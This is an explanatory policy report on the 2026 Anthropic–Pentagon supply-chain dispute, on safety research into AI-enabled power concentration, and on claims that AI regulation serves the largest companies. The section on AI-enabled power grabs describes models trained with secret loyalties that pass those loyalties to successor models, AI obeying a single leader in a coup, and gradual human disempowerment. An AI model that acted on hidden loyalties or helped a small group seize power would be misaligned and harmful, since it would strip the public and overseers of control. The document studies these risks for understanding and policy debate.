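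Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security by declaring it a supply-chain risk, or treat it as essential by using the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

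Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

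Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation challenged there. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. The final rulings also had opposite outcomes.

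| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
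| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The two definitions explain why courts could reject one designation and uphold the other. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which the definitions do not explain.

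### The case for treating a vendor as a risk

The government argued that whoever trains a model keeps some power over its users. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

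The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be "noble", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

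The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in that court. It argued on democratic grounds that decisions about war should belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a company that can withhold or alter critical technology takes part of those decisions away from them. People who distrust the Trump administration might still accept this argument. If a future government used AI to enforce labour law, for example, they wouldn't want the supplier to decide which employers the government could investigate.

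### The case that the government retaliated

Anthropic's evidence about its access to Claude led the government to give up part of its case. The company showed that a deployed Claude model does not change, and that Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it. By August, government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but they still claimed that the government could not trust Anthropic in particular.

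Lin examined the source of this distrust. Before the argument became public, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, along with an agreement worth up to $200 million, while the same two restrictions were in force. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Even after the designation, officials discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

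The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that its refusal to sign had caused the exclusion. That finding is hard to reconcile with the government's claim to Lin that Anthropic might secretly build its own "moral and policy judgments" into the model whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the risk. A defender of the designation could reply that the refusal was a sign of what the company might do later. That is reasonable up to a point, but it would apply to any supplier that openly negotiates a restriction, and such a supplier has been more candid than one that signs and says nothing.

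Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, also criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, and its members sell technology to the government.

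Both sides had something to gain from their account of events. Anthropic said the label had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hegseth wanted to show other suppliers that they would have no veto. On the technical side, they disagree about whether testing could reveal a restriction that a developer had hidden in a new version. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why its own tests would be inadequate, but a hidden restriction could exist even if tests haven't found one.

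On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November, and the designation stands in the meantime. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

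### Is a demand for neutrality a form of political control?

Tech Policy Press argues that the "woke AI" order redefines neutrality in political terms rather than making models neutral. The wording gives this some support, since DEI is the only ideology the order names and all of its examples are complaints from the right. A developer seeking federal contracts would learn from it which kind of slant was likely to cause trouble. Trump's appeal at the signing went well beyond federal suppliers. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him encouraging all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology".

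Supporters of the order reply that the government is a customer. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer citizens' questions has good reason to want accurate and nonpartisan answers, and taxpayers don't owe any company a contract. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Even Lin, who ruled against the government on most points, accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

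American law limits this argument. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the work the government was funding. This suggests that an agency can specify how the AI model it buys should answer, but shouldn't use the contract to control what the company's other customers get. In practice the two are hard to separate, because training a frontier model is so expensive that a company may prefer to sell everybody the version that satisfies its most demanding customer. The order reduces this pressure by accepting disclosure, and companies can also make separate versions, as Anthropic did for national security agencies.

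Judged by its text, the order is closer to a buyer's terms than to censorship, provided that agencies would also object to a model with a right-wing slant. That has not been tested, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic makes it harder to assume, even though that dispute was over military uses and involved other laws. A company that saw a president call a supplier "woke" and cut it off from the whole government might change its model's answers before any agency asked. Outsiders would struggle to prove this, because a change in post-training leaves no public instructions to compare.

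The size of the penalty also matters. A company that turns down the order's terms loses federal sales. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth tried to take away its business with every military contractor as well, including work unrelated to the military. Lin struck down that part, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling did not restore it.

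## What does the safety literature fear from concentrated control?

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon "a warning shot" for a larger danger. They and other AI safety researchers ask whether AI could let a few people in a government or company take and keep control of a country or the world.

### What makes concentration extreme

Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. By their definition, extreme AI-driven power concentration occurs when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

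Ordinary market dominance falls well short of this. Nvidia's position in AI chips gives it large profits and some influence over who gets to build AI. But its customers can still design their own chips, as Google does, and governments can still block its acquisitions or exports. A company or a dictator can do great harm without meeting the definition. The extreme case differs in how many people lose power and how hard it is for them to regain it.

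Hadshar (2025) acknowledges in *Extreme power concentration* that power is already unequal. Almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than 2 billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. Even Nvidia's data centre business would bring in about $430 billion a year at the pace of its October quarter, which is less than 0.5% of world GDP.

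Extreme concentration of power might not look like a dictatorship. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar described a scenario in which America still holds elections. Voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits, and they are content because they are getting richer. But a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what information people see.

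*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the dangers of AI into misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), and systemic risks, which can arise without anyone intending them. It classes power concentration as systemic. That fits some of the routes to concentrated power that researchers describe, but in others, people seize power on purpose.

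### AI-enabled power grabs

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the best-known account of the deliberate route. It starts from the fact that nobody can take over a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a force of rebel troops occupied Berlin, but civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike and his government collapsed within days. Dictators already in power also depend on a coalition of supporters who can abandon them, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out.

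If AI could do the work of those soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader would no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey him or her and not the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model that appears to serve its customers but in fact serves that person. If the model then helps to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.
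- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could have sole use of AI that far exceeds everyone else's in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research.

Some safety researchers propose that AI companies write and enforce rules against helping anyone, including their own executives, seize power. They also want companies to let auditors search models for hidden loyalties and to share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They propose that governments set limits on their own use of AI, supervise frontier developers more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

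Many of these safeguards depend on the people they are meant to restrain. Hadshar concedes that people in authority might remove protections that become inconvenient, and that badly executed plans could backfire. A model that refuses illegitimate orders can obstruct a dictator, but whoever decides which orders are illegitimate gains some influence over an elected government, a problem made familiar by the Pentagon dispute. If companies publish their rules for refusal, outsiders can at least object to them.

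Beraja and colleagues found a fall in police hiring in China, which is some evidence that AI can replace human cooperation, but a state that needs hardly anyone's cooperation is still a forecast.

### A lead that rivals cannot close

A country or company might also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They argue that once AI's contribution rivals the human one, total research effort will grow far faster than ever before, and the world could see a century of technological progress in under ten years. New robots and factories might then speed up the economy too.

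Whether an early lead lasts depends on the kind of growth. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the larger one stays the same number of times bigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if growth itself keeps accelerating. In their toy model, an economy's size at time t is e^(t^n), with n greater than 1. The leader and the follower are on the same curve, but the leader is ahead by an amount of time c:

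leader's size ÷ follower's size = e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

With n = 2 and c = 1, the exponent simplifies to 2t + 1. The leader is about 2.7 times as large as the follower at the start, 20 times at t = 1 and almost 150 times at t = 2. With ordinary growth (n = 1), the ratio would stay at 2.7.

However, the follower in this model always reaches the leader's present size one unit of time later. The growing ratio therefore matters mainly if the leader can use its temporary advantage to stop the follower. It might do so through military force. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe peaceful methods, such as buying up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, filing huge numbers of patents, building in space or on the high seas, and shaping regulations in the leader's favor.

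The model also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. But companies hire each other's staff, copy products and download open-weight models, which should help them catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect uneven progress, with AI speeding up mathematics and computer science more than fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A leader in software could still have to wait for its factories.

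If one group got far enough ahead, AI might help it stay there. Human supporters can change their minds, and when they die, their successors may want something else. But a regime could keep using an unchanged copy of a loyal AI model for as long as the regime lasted.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that could arise without a coup or a sudden leap in technology. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and enforce laws. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

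In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to sell them anything.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. AI systems are also easy to copy and need no minimum wage or safety inspections. If people expect AI to take over a profession, they may stop training for it, which would make employers rely on AI even sooner.

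Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. A government that taxes AI profits would depend less on its citizens' earnings, and automated police could not refuse to fire on a crowd. The changes would also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and so block laws that would slow it down.

People might live well for a long time under such a system. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can make and share their art more widely than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

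Research on AI and inequality usually focuses on whether a few people will gain too much power, but Kulveit and colleagues also fear that power will pass from people to AI systems, which could leave nobody in charge. Splitting a dominant AI company into five would not prevent this and could make matters worse, because competition pushes companies to replace people with AI.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, is more hopeful. It argues that someone will receive the money from automation, so governments could redistribute it, and that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but lose much of their meaning as politicians come to rely on AI to write laws and even to explain them. But their argument doesn't show that voters would lose their influence before they used it to protect themselves.

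Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism from sociology. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback loops that make the problem worse, whereas people organise against technologies they fear and act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, but they think pressure from the economy, the state and culture would wear the resistance down. Jedlička instead thinks the fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

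### When governments no longer need their citizens' work

The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays, also bases its argument on people's economic value, but assumes that humans still run states and companies. It warns, much as von Knebel does, that leaders who no longer needed their citizens' work would have little reason to pay for schools or share the proceeds of AI.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with plentiful oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. But oil states differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onward. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial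 Guinea.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain the difference by the threats rulers faced. Oman's ruler had reason to fear a revolt, so he spent money on the public. But The Intelligence Curse argues that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that fear, leaving the citizens of autocracies with very little to bargain with.

A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, the usual example, found its oil after decades of stable democracy, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

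Norway is only a partial test, because its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and so still needs its citizens to work. The essays propose a rising dependence on AI taxes as a warning sign, which would become worrying if the share of government revenue from AI companies approached the share that Norway or Saudi Arabia (75%) gets from oil. For comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. But Norway is also the essays' main success story, so the share of revenue can't be a reliable sign on its own.

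### Evidence and forecasts

The table separates the premises of the four accounts according to the support they have.

| Account | Premise | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled power grab | Rulers have always needed many people's cooperation | Strong historical evidence |
| | AI can replace most of those people | Limited evidence from policing; mostly a forecast |
| | The AI obeys one small group, and nobody stops it in time | Forecast |
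| Lasting lead | AI's share of the world's cognitive work is growing very quickly | Good evidence |
| | This makes growth keep accelerating | Forecast |
| | Rivals cannot copy or catch the leader | Forecast, with many past cases against it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Some evidence, including from oil states |
| | Competition leads institutions to replace people almost everywhere | Forecast |
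| | Voters and governments cannot reverse the change | Forecast |
| Lost bargaining power | Governments that live on resource income often neglect their citizens | Mixed evidence |
| | Income from AI has the same effect as income from oil | Forecast based on an analogy |
| | Established democracies lose their protection | Forecast, with some evidence against it |

Expert opinion is the nearest thing to a measurement for the forecasts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and may then revise their estimates. Those who rated power centralisation gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The average was 11% if practical, cost-effective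 measures were taken against the risks.

These figures include outcomes milder than a global dictatorship. The survey's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Catastrophic harm could mean the collapse of democracy worldwide or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which single hurricanes have caused. The 95% interval for the 18% figure, 12% to 25%, reflects only how much the experts' answers varied, not how accurate they are.

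The experts considered AI developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks, including power centralisation, even though these organisations are the most likely to gain from it.

### One developer or several?

Making AI obey people would reduce the danger of a machine takeover, but it would not settle which people the AI should obey. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma. A highly capable AI system that pursues the wrong goals might disempower humanity. But one that does exactly what its owners want would give them more power than anyone has ever had, and "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power."

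The same tension appears in the choice between one frontier developer and several. With several, each has a reason to release models before testing them properly, because a rival might release first. Each extra developer also raises the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system or has one stolen. A single developer could pause without losing ground to a rival, and inspectors would have only one organisation to watch. But its customers, its staff and the government would have no alternative to it, and its leaders would have the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues.

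People who agree about all these effects can still give opposite advice if they start from different estimates of the risks. Suppose that moving from several developers to one would halve the risks of misalignment and of misuse by criminals or terrorists, but triple the risk of tyranny. The table shows two imaginary advisers' estimates of the chance of disaster, in per cent.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Tyranny | Total |
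|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A, several developers | 20 | 4 | 3 | 27 |
| Adviser A, one developer | 10 | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| Adviser B, several developers | 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Adviser B, one developer | 2 | 1 | 24 | 27 |

Adviser A should support a single developer and adviser B should oppose one. On these assumptions, centralising development reduces total risk only if misalignment and misuse together are more than four times as likely as tyranny.

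The assumed effects of centralising control matter as much as the starting estimates of risk. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at about 17% for misalignment, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for power centralisation. Under those estimates, having several developers would be safer if centralising tripled the risk of tyranny, but having a single developer would be safer if it raised that risk by only half. This comparison is only a rough illustration, because the survey's categories overlap.

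It isn't certain that having a single developer would reduce the risk of misalignment. A single American project could alarm China and worsen the race between the two countries, while regulation could slow competing companies without merging them. The risks of tyranny and misalignment may also rise together, because anyone who tried to seize a country with AI would have to trust it with an army before others had a chance to test it.

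Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* calls the overall balance of benefits and harms from centralising development very unclear. Its best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Forethought would rather work on measures that help regardless of how many projects there are. This small research organisation also published the papers by MacAskill and Moorhouse and by Davidson and colleagues, so agreement among the three papers is weaker support than agreement among three separate groups would be.

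### Does concentrated power have to end in catastrophe?

Concentrated control of AI is not in itself a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from a harmful event to a permanent disaster needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not support the others. People can hand many decisions to AI and remain in control, provided they can still overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement. A dominant AI company might only charge high prices until a competitor or a court ended its dominance.

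Stead and Hobbs respond by looking at why powerful people have lost power. Their allies turned against them, the public refused to work, a rival overtook them, or they died and their successors had other values. Advanced AI might weaken each of these causes, so AI-backed rule could last longer than earlier kinds. This argument relies on the same forecasts about loyal and capable AI.

A regime also doesn't need to be permanent to be worth preventing. MacAskill and Moorhouse would count a worldwide totalitarian state as a grave problem even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. Most people would still want to prevent a dictatorship that was likely to fall after 50 years.

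### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the speed of change that most of these accounts assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform societies. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and from diffusion, the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods may improve very quickly while diffusion remains slow, because organisations have to change how they work. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines decades later.

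On this view, hospitals, courts and armies will adopt AI especially slowly, because mistakes there are dangerous and regulators are strict. People will have time to notice problems and respond, and much of their work will be supervising AI. That would make explosive growth and a sudden loss of human control unlikely.

Slow diffusion of AI weakens some of these accounts more than others. Gradual disempowerment could happen slowly, although voters would then have more elections in which to resist it. Workers' bargaining power would also erode slowly if employers took decades to replace them. But a power grab needs AI in only a few places, such as an army, a security service or a single company. Governments that feel threatened can adopt it quickly there, as Chinese police did with facial recognition.

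Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power, along with inequality and mass surveillance, among the harms that a normal technology can cause. They disagree with some safety researchers about the remedy. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands would create the concentration that people fear and leave society dependent on those few. They would rather make society resilient enough to cope when many people have the technology, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks.

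### Can rival powers hold one another in check?

Control of AI is still divided among rival companies and governments. If one of them began to dominate, the others would have strong reasons to resist. They could share technology, withhold chips or build systems of their own.

But a balance of power between states does little to protect people from their own governments. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained each other for four decades, yet Soviet citizens had no free election until almost the end. Two governments with automated armies could deter each other in the same way while each ruled its own population without consent.

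The balance could also lead to violence. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a leading power may be tempted to attack before a rival overtakes it. If China expected the United States to gain an overwhelming military advantage, it might use force to prevent that. Once one side was far enough ahead, the other could no longer check it. Rivalry protects people best if AI develops slowly enough for rivals to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect development to be that slow, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it.

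Competition between companies has a different weakness. Customers who dislike one supplier can move to another, so suppliers can restrain each other. But they can restrain a government only if at least one of them can withstand the consequences of refusing it, which was Judge Henderson's worry when she dissented in the Anthropic case.

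## Does AI safety regulation protect the largest companies?

Frontier developers publicly support many of the laws that would restrain them. By mid-July 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and an oversight body led by the United States. Critics on the right and the left suspect regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them and benefit from the result.

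### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that keeps out new airlines may be worth millions of dollars to each existing airline but cost each passenger only a few dollars, so the airlines have good reason to hire lobbyists, while most passengers never hear of the rule. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since it was created in 1938.

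People can also support such a rule for honest reasons. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists wanted less drinking, and the bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this pattern to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if the government protected a few approved companies from startups and open-source rivals.

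We can't tell from the bootleggers' motives whether Sunday closing reduces drinking. The opponents of regulation also include both sincere believers in open competition and investors who would make money from it. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, belongs to both groups.

### The accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* connects the attack to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California AI law. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing".

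Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) explains his claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open-source models. Sacks compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait for approval while China's developers went ahead. He also thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

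Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and runs the investment firm 8VC, made a similar complaint in September. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* quotes him warning of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He objected mainly to people close to Anthropic and OpenAI who fund campaigns for stricter rules.

Lonsdale owns part of Anthropic and would profit if it captured its regulators, so his criticism is more credible than Sacks's on this point. However, he also invests in other technology companies that may prefer fewer rules. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune from technology investments.

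Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies that earn little revenue or spend little on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributes this to the cost of computing. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, despite food safety rules that large chains can probably follow more easily than small restaurants can.

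### A $5 million rule

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on reports, outside tests and compliance staff. A developer with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.01% of it:

$5 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.0001 = 0.01%

If a safety law costs each developer $5 million, a startup with $20 million in revenue pays 25% of its revenue, which could put it out of business. A large developer pays the same sum and may lose a competitor, so it might sensibly support the law even if the law did nothing for safety.

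SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, avoids most of this problem with two thresholds. It applies to "frontier developers", which have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks.

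The table assumes that the full duties cost $5 million and the lighter ones $500,000. Both figures are invented to show how the thresholds shift the burden.

| Imaginary developer | Share of revenue if everyone pays $5 million | Share of revenue with SB 53's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion in revenue, frontier model | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $600 million in revenue, frontier model | 0.83% | 0.83% |
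| $400 million in revenue, frontier model | 1.25% | 0.125% |
| $20 million in revenue, no frontier model | 25% | 0% |

The startup now pays nothing. The developer with $600 million in revenue, which has just grown large enough to challenge the leaders, pays the largest share of its revenue, 83 times the share the biggest developer pays. But that share is 0.83%, which is unlikely to decide whether the company survives, because a frontier developer spends far more than that on computing. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of the biggest developer's revenue. A critic could more plausibly complain that the law requires too little of large companies.

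The computing threshold also affects which companies a law covers. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many startups could raise. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft federal bill from Anthropic for using the 10²⁵ threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year unless lawmakers raise it or add a revenue test.

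### Amodei's November plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves its successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. The table lists the likely commercial effects of the main measures.

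| Measure | Who would bear most of the cost | Who might gain commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for each new frontier model, and disclosure of serious incidents | Frontier developers that do less of this now | Developers that already do it |
| Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Frontier developers, especially those with few staff to spare | Testing companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Frontier developers that would have to open their offices and secrets | Anthropic, which has already begun working with such evaluators |
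| Government power to block training or release | Whoever is closest to a dangerous capability | Rivals whose models are already on sale |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to improve later ones | Developers that rely most on their newest model for research | Followers, if their own models escape the wait |

Most of the direct costs would fall on a few rich companies, which counts against Sacks's version of the charge. But the leading company can also gain from a rule that slows everyone. The political scientist Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but does not want the industry to regulate itself.

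Whether the waiting period would protect Anthropic's lead depends on which models have to wait. If the leader and a follower both have to wait 75 days after each new model, the gap between them stays about the same. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, the follower can gain up to 75 days each time. Amodei's proposal covers a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", but the passage Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* gives no baseline for that comparison.

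Anthropic has also accepted some delays that no law yet requires. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses any model that advances the frontier to help improve later models. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

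Lifland's AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. It expects more from the waiting periods of 60 to 90 days, estimating that if every company observed them from January 2027, AI would take over AI research about two months later. These estimates are about safety benefits, so they don't contradict Amodei's claim about commercial cost. But a measure can be commercially costly to Anthropic and still do little for safety, and outsiders have only the company's own account of why it delayed the training.

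Amodei's plan drew opposition from both sides. Sacks called it regulatory capture, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Lifland supports the risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and accepts a government power to block models because he trusts companies even less than the government. But he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

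Anthropic's main competitors were more sympathetic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the day the essay appeared, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits. Their support suggests that the plan does not simply serve Anthropic, but the leading companies could still benefit together at the expense of everyone else.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

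Amodei took the phrase in his titles from an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and staff of smaller developers such as Thinking Machines.

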